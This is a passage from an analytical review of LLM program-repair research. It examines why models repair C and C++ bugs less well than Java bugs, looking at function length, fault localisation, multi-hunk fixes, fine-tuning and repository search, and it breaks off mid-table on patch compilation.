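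Sun and colleagues looked instead at the kinds of edits that repairs involve. They used GumTree, which compares the syntax trees of two versions of a program, to count how often each type of code element changed across all correctly repaired bugs. In Java, the most common changes were to expressions with an operator between two values, such as `a < b` (175 changes), and to `if` statements (135). In C, the most common were to bracketed expressions, expressions with an operator between two values, and `if` statements, with more than 90 changes each. In Python, the most common were to names of variables and functions (138). The researchers conclude that the operations a language requires affect how well models repair code written in it.

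These counts are weak evidence that models struggle with the edits C requires, because they include only successful repairs. Showing that would require knowing which edits the failed bugs needed and comparing success rates for each kind. The Java and C lists are also more alike than they look, because GumTree can label the same code differently in each language. For example, it calls `a < b` an "infix expression" in Java and a "binary expression" in C. Finally, about 95% of the successes behind the C counts came from small student assignments, where the four models made 282 correct repairs, compared with only 15 on BugsC++. The Java counts draw on Defects4J as well as on assignments and contests.

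### Training on more C and C++ fixes

If models lack practice in repairing C and C++, training them on such repairs should help. Wang and colleagues tried this with 20,591 commits, each changing one function, from 1,100 C and C++ projects that had test suites. To keep bugs and fixes from the Defects4C benchmark out of the training data, they converted every code sample into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and discarded any whose vector was nearly identical to that of a Defects4C bug or fix. They also dropped samples longer than 2,048 tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

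They trained with a technique called LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the trained model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. Wang and colleagues set $r$ to 8. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method is cheap, but it limits how much a model can change.

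The researchers compared four models before and after training on seven measures each. Of the 28 scores, 21 improved. The average relative gain was 85%, but many of the starting scores were close to zero. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct raised its pass@1 at a temperature of 0.8 from 2.2% to 3.9%, which is a relative gain of 79% but fewer than two more bugs in every hundred. The highest pass@1 after training was 4.92%, by CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which had scored 4.81% before. With 100 tries per bug, the results were mixed:

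| Model | pass@100 at temperature 0.2 | pass@100 at temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Base | 0.0% → 2.9% | 14.3% → 20.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 24.9% → 17.1% | 45.7% → 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Base | 0.0% → 2.4% | 12.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 25.7% → 20.8% | 33.9% → 41.2% |

At the lower temperature, both instruction-trained models did worse after this training, possibly because the training made their patches more alike, so 100 tries covered fewer different ideas. The base models scored zero at that temperature before the training, and their small gains may reflect learning the required answer format more than learning to repair C++.

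Wang and colleagues also examined why CodeLlama-7B-Instruct failed on the vulnerabilities. After training, failures on fixes that mainly delete code fell by 2.9 percentage points, or about three of the 102 vulnerabilities. Failures caused by missing information from outside the function fell by 1.9 points, or about two vulnerabilities. Failures on fixes that are long or scattered over several places, the largest group, did not decrease.

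These results show that a modest amount of extra training does not close the gap, but training could still matter. The training set was tiny next to the 14.9 million C and C++ files in StarCoder's data, and LoRA allowed only a small adjustment to the model. Many of the samples may not have been bug fixes. The researchers did not check them by hand, and reviewers who checked similar commits for the benchmark rejected more than nine in ten. The experiment also had no Java counterpart. If training on 20,000 Java commits had raised Defects4J scores just as little, the training method would be a more likely reason for the small gains than C++ itself.

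### Other languages and newer models

A comparison of four other languages shows how easily a benchmark can create an apparent gap between languages. Campos and colleagues gave 13 models single-hunk bugs from real projects, along with the faulty function but no information about the tests. A different model performed best in each language.

| Language | Bugs | Best model | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
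| Java | 264 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| PHP | 129 | DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.4% |
| JavaScript | 72 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.5% |
| Python | 82 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% |

Nine of the 13 models scored highest on Java. Their average pass@1 was 14.0% on Java and 5.6% on Python, even though Python is one of the languages that code models handle best. On the matched contest tasks in ConDefects, older models had repaired Python as well as Java. Campos and colleagues traced much of the difference to indentation, which Python uses to mark which lines belong together. Most of the models often returned code with the wrong indentation. The Gemini models made far fewer of these mistakes, which helps explain why one of them led in Python. Much of the gap therefore came from a rule of the language, but the rule concerns formatting, and an automatic clean-up step might fix the errors.

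The ranking of the languages also changed with the prompt, so Java's lead on project benchmarks is not a fixed property of the models. Campos and colleagues retested six of the models on 100 bugs per language. When the prompt contained only the function, five of the six did better on Java than on Python. When it also included the failing test and its error message, four of the six did better on Python. The distilled DeepSeek R1 rose from 6.3% to 40.1% on Python and from 17.2% to 32.8% on Java. The study includes no C or C++, so it does not show whether the same information would narrow the gap for those languages.

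All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages. Each model wrote one solution per problem in each language. Of the 1,287 model-problem pairs, 89.2% had accepted solutions in all seven languages, 10.3% in only some, and the remaining six pairs in none.

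The 89.2% partly reflects how good the models were overall. They passed 96.8% of the time, so about 80% of pairs would have passed in all seven languages even if success in each language were independent. The failure rates for each language are more informative, ranging from 2.6% in TypeScript to 4.2% in C++. C++ was the hardest language, but its failure rate was only 1.6 points above the lowest. It is also the least used of the seven on GitHub. Rua and colleagues found that pass rates tended to be lower in less popular languages, though with only seven languages the trend fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). This fits the idea that exposure to a language matters, but the effect is far too small to explain a drop of three quarters in repair rates.

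PerfArena measures how well models write new code, not how well they repair existing code. Its problems are public and were almost certainly in the models' training data, as Rua and colleagues acknowledge. Results were less uniform on its harder set, ten compute-intensive programs that each model had to write in full, where only 77 of 130 pairs (59.2%) had the same outcome in every language. Some of that variation is chance, because each model had a single try. Still, equal performance across languages on short exercises, even by the models of late 2026, does not guarantee equal performance on longer programs.

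## Long functions, large fixes and finding the faulty line

In the BugsC++ comparison, each model was given the faulty function but had to find the line to change. Because it returned the whole function, it also had to copy every other line correctly. Both tasks get harder as functions get longer, since there are more lines to search and copy.

Copying errors could add up in longer functions. Suppose a fix changes one line, and a model copies each of the other lines correctly 99% of the time, independently of the rest. It would copy all the other lines correctly in about 60% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰) for a 51-line function and about 19% (0.99¹⁶⁵) for a 166-line function. At 99.9% per line, the figures would be 95% and 85%. Many real copying errors are harmless, so the calculation only illustrates how the risk grows with function length.

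Repeated attempts make up for random copying errors, since even a 19% chance of an error-free copy would yield dozens of them in 200 tries. But repetition doesn't help if the model picks the same wrong line every time, because all 200 patches will be wrong.

### Similar bugs in 51 lines and in 166

Sun and colleagues illustrate the drop with two similar bugs, one in a 166-line C++ function and the other, Lang-51 from the Commons Lang library, in a 51-line Java function. All four models failed to fix the C++ bug, which the researchers blame on the function's length because it made the faulty code hard to find. They report that 76% of DeepSeek-Coder's patches changed the wrong place and 20% did not compile, but do not make clear whether these shares cover this bug alone or a larger set of patches. If the two groups do not overlap, only 4% of the patches compiled and changed the right place.

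One pair of bugs cannot show that length was the cause, because the two functions also differ in language and project. Stronger evidence comes from the six benchmarks that Sun and colleagues used. In all six, the median repaired function was shorter than the median unrepaired one, and success fell sharply above 100 lines. Language differences cannot explain this pattern, because it also appears within the Java benchmarks and the Python one. However, long functions may also need larger fixes or depend on more code elsewhere, and the researchers did not separate these effects.

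They also did not test whether length accounts for the gap between Java and C++. One way to do so is to sort the bugs into bands by function length and compare the languages within each band. The overall repair rate is an average over the bands:

$$\text{repair rate} = \sum_b w_b\, r_b$$

where $w_b$ is the share of bugs in band $b$ and $r_b$ is the repair rate in that band. In the following invented example, the language makes no difference to the chance of repairing a function of a given length.

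| Function length | Repair rate in both languages | Share of Java bugs | Share of C++ bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 lines | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| 31 to 100 lines | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Over 100 lines | 2% | 10% | 50% |

The overall rates would be 18.2% for Java and 9.0% for C++, a twofold difference due entirely to length. With real data, researchers could apply the Java mix of lengths to the C++ repair rates. Any remaining gap would come from something other than length.

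A logistic regression does the same job without bands. If $p$ is the chance of a correct repair, $L$ is the number of lines, and $C$ is 1 for C and C++ and 0 for Java, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 \log L$$

Here $\beta_1$ measures the difference between the languages for functions of equal length. Further terms could account for the size of the fix and the project.

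Sun and colleagues released all their patches, so others could try this analysis, but BugsC++ offers little data for it. The four models made only 15 correct repairs between them, and some of those may fix the same bug. Counting every patch that passed the tests would provide more cases, but the result would depend partly on how strict each project's tests are.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) shows why such adjustments matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of issues from Python repositories, the agent resolved 81.7% of issues when its patch changed one to four lines, but only 41.7% when it changed more than 100. When a regression included measures of how well other systems had done on each issue, those measures were by far the strongest predictors of success. Large patches were therefore partly a sign of hard issues. Long functions could likewise contain bugs that would be hard to fix even in shorter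 functions.

### Newer models on longer code

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that length still matters for newer models. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 212 small changes, 187 of them bug fixes, from eight C projects. For each change, the models received the whole source file, the name of the function to change and the developer's description. Each model had one attempt, and two reviewers judged the result.

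| Model | Mean function length, successes | Mean function length, failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.4 lines | 105.7 lines | 0.0001 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.5 lines | 94.2 lines | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 101.8 lines | 151.2 lines | 0.0575 |

Large fixes cannot be the whole reason, because the median bug fix changed only four lines. The projects also differ in more than function length. GPT-4o succeeded on 60% of the changes in Collections-C, a small library, and on 13.3% in FFmpeg, a very large video-processing project. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from other differences between the projects. As functions grew, the success rate rose at first, possibly because very short functions gave the models too little information, and then dropped.

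Stronger models show a similar pattern in a more controlled test. Mastora and Sullivan (2026), in *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair*, studied C programs that engineers convert into circuit designs. They inserted eight types of bug into programs from three collections and asked each model to return the complete corrected file, without telling it where the bug was. These are the pass@1 scores:

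| Collection | Typical amount of code | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHStone | about 40 KB | 37.6% | 44.9% |
| MachSuite | 3–4 KB | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Polybench | 3–4 KB | 89.5% | 90.9% |

Mastora and Sullivan say the mix of bug types was identical across the collections, but their own counts differ. Bit-shift errors, which all the models found hard, make up 7 of the 41 bugs in CHStone and only 1 of the 40 in MachSuite. This difference does not explain the gap, because even if Claude Opus 4.6 had failed on all seven, it would have scored about 54% on the other CHStone bugs, still far below 90%.

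The kind of program is a more serious alternative explanation. CHStone consists largely of encryption and audio-coding programs, while the other two collections contain compact algorithms. Success also fell within CHStone as files got longer (rank correlation −0.389, p = 0.012). But 33 of its 41 bugs come from two programs, so that trend could also reflect differences between programs.

A limit on output may also have lowered the CHStone scores. The researchers capped each answer at 16,384 tokens, and a 40 KB file probably takes up well over half of that, leaving limited room for explanation or reasoning. In the single-round test on Defects4C, where Wang and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens, about 19% of CodeLlama-Instruct-34B's answers ended before the patch was complete because the model wrote long explanations.

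The effect of length can begin well below 40 KB. *RepoDebug* (2025), a debugging benchmark in several languages, compares code of under 500 tokens with code of 500 to 1,000. All six of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were 16% to 37% lower, in relative terms, on the longer code.

The bug's position may matter too. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) found that models located faults most accurately in the first quarter of a program and least accurately in the last. Later faults could simply have been harder to locate. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) tested for this by moving the same vulnerable code to different positions in a file and varying the file's size. According to its full title, models can be "lost in the end".

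None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The tests are evidence that longer functions cause more failures, but they do not show how much of the gap between Java and C++ is due to length, because they do not compare the two languages at equal function lengths.

### The value of knowing the faulty line

If finding the faulty line is a large part of the problem, revealing it to the model should help. Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in C++ in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*. In October 2025 they collected 1,914 submissions from AtCoder and paired each wrong program with the same contestant's corrected version. They kept the 640 bugs whose fixes changed no more than five lines. The data is newer than the training data of the GPT and Llama models they tested, but this can't be confirmed for DeepSeek, which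 does not publish its cutoff date.

The researchers compared three levels of information about the bug's location. At line level, comments marked the faulty lines. At hunk level, comments marked a block containing the faulty lines and a few correct lines around them. In the third setting, the model was given no location. In every setting, the model was also given the contest problem, the error message and up to three failing tests.

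DeepSeek-V3.2, without its reasoning mode, tried to repair all 640 bugs at each level using two methods. One was ChatRepair, the conversational method from the Java comparison. The other was CodeCorrector, in which the model analyses the program and proposes a direction for the repair before writing a patch. The model had up to ten rounds per bug, and any patch that passed the tests counted as a repair.

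| Given location | CodeCorrector | ChatRepair | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines | 295 (46.1%) | 292 (45.6%) | 1 (reference) |
| Hunk | 179 (28.0%) | 237 (37.0%) | 0.582 |
| None | 112 (17.5%) | 205 (32.0%) | 0.399 |

Across both methods, the odds of repair (successes divided by failures) were 0.85 with the faulty lines marked (587 successes, 693 failures) and 0.33 without a location (317 successes, 963 failures). Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.39, close to the 0.399 that Liu and colleagues obtained from a logistic regression. Both odds ratios in the table differ significantly from 1 (p < 0.001).

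Without the location, CodeCorrector's score fell by 29 percentage points but ChatRepair's by only 14, although the two methods were almost equal with the faulty lines marked. A good repair method can therefore make up for some of the missing information. Marking the hunk instead of the line still points to a small part of the program, but it lowered CodeCorrector's score by 18 points and ChatRepair's by 9.

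Liu and colleagues also conclude that precise localisation matters less for complex bugs. They measured complexity partly by how many types of edit a fix needs: inserting, deleting, moving or relabelling parts of the program's syntax tree. For bugs that need all four, the odds ratio for repair without a location was 0.561 and not statistically significant (p = 0.092), compared with 0.336 for bugs that need only one. But only 83 bugs needed all four, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The pattern is also uneven, because giving the hunk instead of the line roughly halved the odds of repair both for the simplest one-line fixes (0.502) and for fixes with several hunks, at least one of them longer than a line (0.497).

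More capable models repaired many of the harder bugs when given the faulty lines. The researchers selected 211 bugs of moderate complexity, leaving out those that most of the cheaper configurations had already repaired. With ChatRepair, GPT-5 repaired 175 of them (83%), and a higher reasoning setting added only three more. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 75 without reasoning and another 64 with it. These experiments used only line-level localisation, so they do not show how well GPT-5 or the reasoning models would find the faulty lines themselves.

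The models also rewrote more code when they were not given the bug's location. With CodeCorrector, the share of lines in a repaired program that were unchanged from the original fell from 85% to 54%. With ChatRepair, it fell from 92% to 85%.

Other studies have also found that newer models often change more code than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave models bugs with a known minimal fix. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 82.3% of tasks at a high reasoning setting, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed more than 76% of unit tests, but no more than 45% of their edits were necessary by the benchmark's measure.

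Extra edits don't always make a repair fail, and trying to prevent them can make results worse. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) found that a detailed prompt demanding minimal changes kept more of the original code but reduced the number of problems solved. In the study by Chong and colleagues, reviewers attributed only nine of GPT-4o's 143 failures to the deletion of unrelated code. In one, the model changed how a parser treats backslashes but also removed three branches that handled other characters. The reviewers classed 76 failures as wrong solutions, a category that includes edits in the wrong place and incorrect edits in the right place. So damage to correct code seems to cause far fewer failures than not finding the right change.

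### Fixes in several places

A bug can also be hard to repair because its fix is large or scattered, even in a short function. In one change tested by Chong and colleagues, fixing a memory leak required releasing references at two points in a function. GPT-4o added the first release and missed the second. If a model had an independent 60% chance of getting each hunk right, it would complete a three-hunk fix about 22% of the time.

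Real hunks often depend on one another, which can make repair even harder. *Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Defects4J bug in which one hunk must record a setting and a hunk in another file must use it. Neither edit works alone, so the tests cannot confirm that the first is right until the second is in place.

Multi-hunk Java bugs remain difficult for a recent model. *BRIEF* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on 835 Defects4J bugs, first with two existing repair systems, RepairAgent and ReinFix, and then with an added plan that combined evidence from the documentation, code and failing tests. The table gives correct repairs.

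| System | Single-hunk bugs (463) | Multi-hunk bugs (372) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 54 (11.7%) | 5 (1.3%) |
| RepairAgent with plan | 202 (43.6%) | 54 (14.5%) |
| ReinFix | 184 (39.7%) | 19 (5.1%) |
| ReinFix with plan | 288 (62.2%) | 39 (10.5%) |

With the plan, ReinFix repaired single-hunk bugs about six times as often as multi-hunk ones. Some of the multi-hunk fixes span several functions or files, so this ratio overstates the effect of scattered edits within one function. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) suggests that part of the difficulty is finding all the faulty lines. When models had to name every faulty line in a Defects4J file, their pass@10 stayed below 10% if there were three or more.

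Some coding agents do much better. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four agents on 404 multi-hunk bugs in Java and Python. Claude Code's patches passed all the tests for 92.8% of the bugs, and Qwen Code's for 27.0%. Success fell as the edits became more varied and scattered. This standard is more lenient than that of Su and colleagues, because a patch only had to pass the tests. Each agent edited all the files the developer had changed for at most 75.3% of the bugs, so Claude Code must have passed the tests on at least 17% of the bugs without editing all of those files. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives, and others may be wrong in ways the tests miss.

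The C and C++ bugs in Defects4C need scattered fixes less often than the Java bugs that ChatRepair attempted. In Defects4C, 46 of the 350 faults (13%) have fixes scattered across a function, compared with 101 of the 255 single-function bugs (40%) in the Java set. Scattered fixes therefore cannot explain the lower scores on Defects4C, although its continuous hunks could be longer than those in Java.

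Longer hunks seem harder to repair, at least in short fixes. For each of their 640 contest bugs, Liu and colleagues checked whether any of six combinations of method and low-cost model had repaired it with the faulty lines marked. At least one combination repaired 78.5% of the bugs with a one-line fix, but only 50.0% of those with a single longer hunk. For bugs with several hunks, the rate was 58.2% when every hunk was one line and 50.0% otherwise. The differences among the last three groups were not statistically significant. No fix changed more than five lines, so the results provide little evidence about large fixes.

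### Information outside the function

A model may also find the right line but lack the information to correct it. Wang and colleagues attributed CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's failures on the Defects4C vulnerabilities, before the extra training, to four main causes.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The correct fix is long or has several hunks | 52.0% |
| The fix needs information from outside the function | 28.4% |
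| The fix mainly deletes code | 9.8% |
| Only one test provides feedback | 9.8% |

The paper's text names long fixes and limited test feedback as the most common causes, but in its figures missing information was almost three times as common as limited feedback. The shares correspond to 53, 29, 10 and 10 of the 102 vulnerabilities. Only 46 faults in the whole benchmark have scattered fixes, so at least seven of the 53 in the largest group must have fixes in one continuous block. This group therefore reflects how long the fixes are as well as how scattered they are.

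These shares describe one small model from 2023, and they cover vulnerabilities, not ordinary bugs. Each failure is counted under only one cause, although a long fix may need outside information too. Without knowing how many successful repairs had the same features, we can't tell how much each feature lowers the chance of success. For example, if half of all the vulnerabilities needed long fixes, about half of the failures would involve long fixes even if long fixes were no harder than short ones.

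Supplying the missing information can make repair harder because it gives the model more code to search. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compared prompts with different amounts of surrounding code. Extra context made repair worse in 61 of 177 comparisons. In one case from SymPy, a Python mathematics library, additional files led the model to edit an unrelated file. A test for C++ could compare prompts that add only the type definitions and macros a fix depends on with prompts that add the same amount of irrelevant code. The difference in repair rates would measure the value of the missing information separately from the effect of a longer prompt.

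## Finding the faulty code in a whole C++ repository

In the BugsC++ and Defects4C experiments, researchers gave the model the faulty function. An agent that starts from a bug report must first find that function in a codebase that may have thousands of files.

Many agents search with text tools such as `grep`, which lists every line that matches a given string or pattern. This works well when the bug report names a function or quotes an error message, but many reports do neither. In *Multi-CoLoR*, Vats, De and colleagues (2026) counted the words that looked like names in code, such as `last_index` or `LastIndex`, in 2,563 bug reports from the chip maker AMD. They found fewer than two in 64.2% of the reports, compared with 24.4% of the reports in SWE-bench, the Python benchmark on which developers test many of their agents.

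### One name with several meanings

Even when a report does contain a name, that name can stand for several things in C++. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InfCode-C++*, give the example of a project in which `Search` is both a function and a class. Here is an extended version:

```cpp
// window.h
class Search;                            // forward declaration

// text_utils.h
namespace text {
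    bool Search(const std::string& s);   // free function
    bool Search(char c);                 // overload of that function
}

// search.h
class Search {                           // class definition
public:
    Search(int limit);                   // constructor
    bool run();
};
```

Suppose an agent needs the definition of the class `Search`. A text search for that name returns five lines, and the definition starts on only one of them. The forward declaration in `window.h` declares the class without defining it. The two functions in `text_utils.h` are standalone and unrelated to the class. The constructor, which sets up new objects, appears because it always has the same name as its class. In a real project, the search would also return every comment and call containing the name, and every longer name that includes it, such as `SearchManager`.

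A more precise pattern helps, but it can miss the definition. Searching for `class Search {` works here, but it would fail if the brace were on the next line, or if the class inherited from another and began `class Search : public Task {`. A capable model can try several patterns, so the ambiguity probably slows the search more often than it makes it fail.

Java has constructors and overloads too, but it has no forward declarations and no functions outside classes. It also requires a public top-level class to be in a file of the same name, so an agent looking for a public class called `Search` can open `Search.java` directly.

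### How InfCode-C++ searches and repairs

Dong and colleagues designed InfCode-C++ to avoid relying on text search. Before any repair, it builds two indexes of the codebase. One comes from the syntax tree, and it records where each class and function is defined, which classes inherit from which, and which functions call which. The other links descriptions of features to the files, classes and functions that implement them. The system then works through five steps:

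1. **Reproduce the failure.** An agent turns the bug report into a test that fails on the current code. It has up to 20 turns, each of which is one call to the model.
2. **Retrieve code by purpose.** A second agent describes the relevant feature in words, for instance "components responsible for data serialization", and gets back the code that implements it.
3. **Query the syntax tree.** Within that code, the same agent looks up exact definitions and relationships. `FindClass` would return only the class definition in the example above, `FindFunction` looks for a function within a stated scope, and `GetInheritanceChain` lists a class's parents and descendants.
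4. **Generate patches.** The agent writes ten candidate patches. It has up to 50 turns for searching and patching.
5. **Select one.** A third agent merges equivalent patches and discards those that change only comments or formatting. It runs the others against the reproducing test, the project's own tests and some extra tests that it writes. If several patches survive, a language model votes on them.

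Syntax-tree queries cannot always determine which function a call refers to. If the program calls `text::Search(x)`, the compiler chooses between the two overloads by the type of `x`, which may depend on a declaration in another file that the calling file's syntax tree does not contain.

### Separating the method from the model

Dong and colleagues tested the system on the 129 C++ issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a benchmark of GitHub issues in several programming languages. They compared it with the published scores of three systems adapted from agents for Python. The table shows the share of issues each system resolved.

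| System | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfCode-C++ | 13.20% | not tested | 25.58% |
| MopenHands | 7.75% | 14.73% | not tested |
| MSWE-agent | 7.75% | 11.63% | not tested |
| MAgentless | 1.55% | 3.88% | not tested |

InfCode-C++ with GPT-5 resolved 33 issues, compared with 19 for the strongest earlier system, MopenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two systems differ in both method and model, and GPT-5 is the newer model.

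DeepSeek-V3 allows a fairer comparison because all four systems used it. With it, InfCode-C++ resolved 17 issues and MopenHands 10. Switching InfCode-C++ from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-5 resolved another 16 issues, more than twice the seven-issue gap between the two systems. The model therefore seems to have mattered more than the search tools.

Even the gain of seven issues is uncertain. A standard test that treats the two results as independent gives p ≈ 0.15, although a test that paired results by issue might be more sensitive. InfCode-C++ also chose among ten patches for each issue, so some of its advantage may come from more attempts rather than better search.

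### What each part contributes

Dong and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5 throughout.

| Part removed | Issues resolved | Issues lost | Average turns to write a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 (25.58%) | – | 28.1 |
| Patch selection | 29 (22.48%) | 4 | not given |
| Reproducing test | 26 (20.16%) | 7 | not given |
| Retrieval by purpose | 25 (19.37%) | 8 | 35.3 |
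| Syntax-tree queries | 22 (17.05%) | 11 | 45.3 |

The two retrieval parts made the most difference, as one would expect if search is a major obstacle in C++. Their results differ by only three issues, which is too few to show which matters more. The losses from removing each part total 30 issues. If those losses were independent, GPT-5 would resolve only three issues without any of the parts. MopenHands resolved far more than that with an older model, so several parts must help with the same issues.

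The turn limit may also have contributed to the largest loss. Without syntax-tree queries, the agent used an average of 45.3 of its 50 turns, so many attempts probably reached or nearly reached the limit. With more turns, the agent might have found more of the faulty code by text search alone.

### Search in a larger codebase

The Multi-SWE-bench projects are small for C++ software. All 129 issues come from five libraries with at most 477 files each, and 41 of the issues come from a text-formatting library with only 25 files. The AMD repository that Vats and colleagues studied has more than 70,000 files, written in C++ and QML, a language for describing user interfaces.

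Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched this repository in several ways to find the files to change for 73 bugs with fixes in C++. A search succeeded if the developers' fix changed at least one of the five files suggested.

| Search method | Success on C++ bugs |
|---|---|
| Text search | 44.28% |
| Text search and similar past bugs | 55.71% |
| Code graph | 57.53% |
| Similar past bugs alone | 64.55% |
| Code graph and similar past bugs | 75.34% |

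The code graph is a map of how files, classes and functions contain, include, inherit from and call one another. It raised success by 13 percentage points over text search in C++, compared with 29 points in QML. The past-bug method looks up earlier reports that resemble the new one and returns the files that were changed to fix those bugs. It doesn't examine any code, but it did better on C++ bugs than either text search or the code graph.

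This result may not carry over to other projects. Vats and colleagues note that many AMD reports repeat earlier ones, which makes old fixes unusually useful for finding new faults. They also restricted each search to C++ in advance, but a developer with a new report may not know which language contains the fault. When the searches covered both languages, the combined method succeeded 63.33% of the time, only seven percentage points more than text search.

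### Learning to search

The disadvantage of text search depends partly on how well the agent uses it. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (October 2026) compared `grep` with a tool that finds code from a plain-language description. They trained models with fewer than two billion parameters to find the files that a fix must change, then tested them on 300 issues in seven languages, including C++ and Java. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of relevant files that the agent finds with the share of its suggestions that are relevant.

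Before training, one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 17.0 points higher with search by description than with `grep`. After two stages of training, the difference fell to 3.8 points (54.0 against 50.2). A model can therefore learn to make up for much of the disadvantage of using `grep`.

A model's skill at text search is partly specific to the languages it trains on. Lasbordes and colleagues repeated the first stage of training with the same number of examples, all in Python. Across three models, the average score on the other languages was 14.9 points lower than after multilingual training when the agent searched with `grep`, but only 2.1 points lower when it searched by description. An agent using `grep` has to guess what a name or declaration looks like in the project's language, while a description can stay the same across languages.

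This could put C++ at a disadvantage, because this kind of training data contains few C++ examples. The multilingual training set for search by description had 13,452 examples, of which 1,433 were in Java and only 115 in C++. But the scores are averages over seven languages, so they do not show whether the models did worse at searching C++ than Java.

Other multilingual averages contain even less information about C++. *SweRank+* (Gangi Reddy, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a GPT-5 agent that ranks the functions most likely to need changes. Its top ten included every function that needed changing for 81.74% of issues in SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and for 73.08% in SWE-bench Multilingual. But only 12 of the 300 tasks in the multilingual set are in C++, compared with 43 in Java, according to SWE-bench's website. In November 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark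 scores, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 96.6% on the same set. The remaining failures, about ten, could all be C++ tasks.

### When the right file does not lead to a repair

Dong and colleagues also measured how often InfCode-C++ found the right place. It identified the correct file for 55.10% of issues and the correct function for 42.10%, and it resolved 25.58%. If every resolved issue was one where it had found the correct file, the share of correctly located files that still led to no repair is

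$$1 - \frac{25.58}{55.10} \approx 54\%$$

This is a minimum, because if the system resolved some issues by changing a different file, it must have failed to resolve more of the ones it located correctly. The same calculation for functions gives at least 39%.

On the same assumption, the issues divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Wrong file | 44.9% |
| Right file, wrong function | 13.0% |
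| Right function, no repair | 16.5% |
| Resolved | 25.6% |

More than three quarters of the unresolved issues fall into the first two rows, which supports Dong and colleagues' view that finding the fault is a bigger obstacle than writing the patch. But better search would not resolve all of these issues, because faults that are hard to find may also be hard to fix. The agent might have failed on many of them even if it had been given the right function.

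Neither localisation rate corresponds to a whole number of issues out of 129, so both need some caution. Dong and colleagues may have measured them on a subset, in which case the division above is only approximate.

The InfCode-C++ paper names failure to reproduce the bug as the other main obstacle. The system produced a failing test that reproduced the bug for only 28.81% of issues, and the paper says the rest could go no further. Its other results contradict this. The system found the correct file for almost twice as many issues as it reproduced, and although a failing test helps, it still resolved 20.16% of issues with the reproduction step removed.

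Sun and colleagues gave their models the faulty function in both languages, so the difficulty of searching C++ code cannot explain the drop from Defects4J to BugsC++. In a whole repository, a model must also find the faulty code, and it can fail at that step too.

Dong and colleagues tested only C++, and a Java agent might also fail on half of the issues for which it finds the right file. It is therefore unclear whether the work after finding the file is harder in C++ than in Java. Running one agent on both languages would help answer this. The share of issues for which the agent finds the right file would measure the difficulty of search, and the share of those issues that it resolves would measure the difficulty of the work that follows.

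## Patches that do not compile or cannot be applied

A patch can fail before any test runs, even when the model has found the faulty code and chosen the right change. The testing software has to extract the code from the model's answer, put it into the project, compile the changed files, link the program and start the tests. An error at any of these steps usually counts as a failed repair, just as a wrong fix does.

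### From the model's answer to a running test

Models often surround their code with explanation, so the software must first find the patch in the answer. If the answer reaches its length limit before the function's closing brace, there is no complete function to extract.

The next step depends on the format. In the BugsC++ comparison the model returned a whole function, and the software swapped it for the old one. Other systems ask for a *unified diff*, which lists the changed lines with their position and a few unchanged lines around them. For `last_index` it might look like this:

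```diff
@@ -12,5 +12,5 @@
 int last_index(const int *a, int n, int key) {
-    for (int i = n - 1; i > 0; i--)
+    for (int i = n - 1; i >= 0; i--)
         if (a[i] == key) return i;
     return -1;
 }
```

The top line means the change starts at line 12 and covers five lines in both versions. If the model writes 6 there instead of 5, or miscopies one of the unchanged lines, Git rejects the patch even if the fix is correct.

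A patch that applies may still fail to compile or link. Suppose a C++ project defines `last_index` in a source file and declares it in a header that other files include. The table shows four changes a model might make, and what the same change would do in Java.

| Change in the patch | Result in C++ | Result in Java |
|---|---|---|
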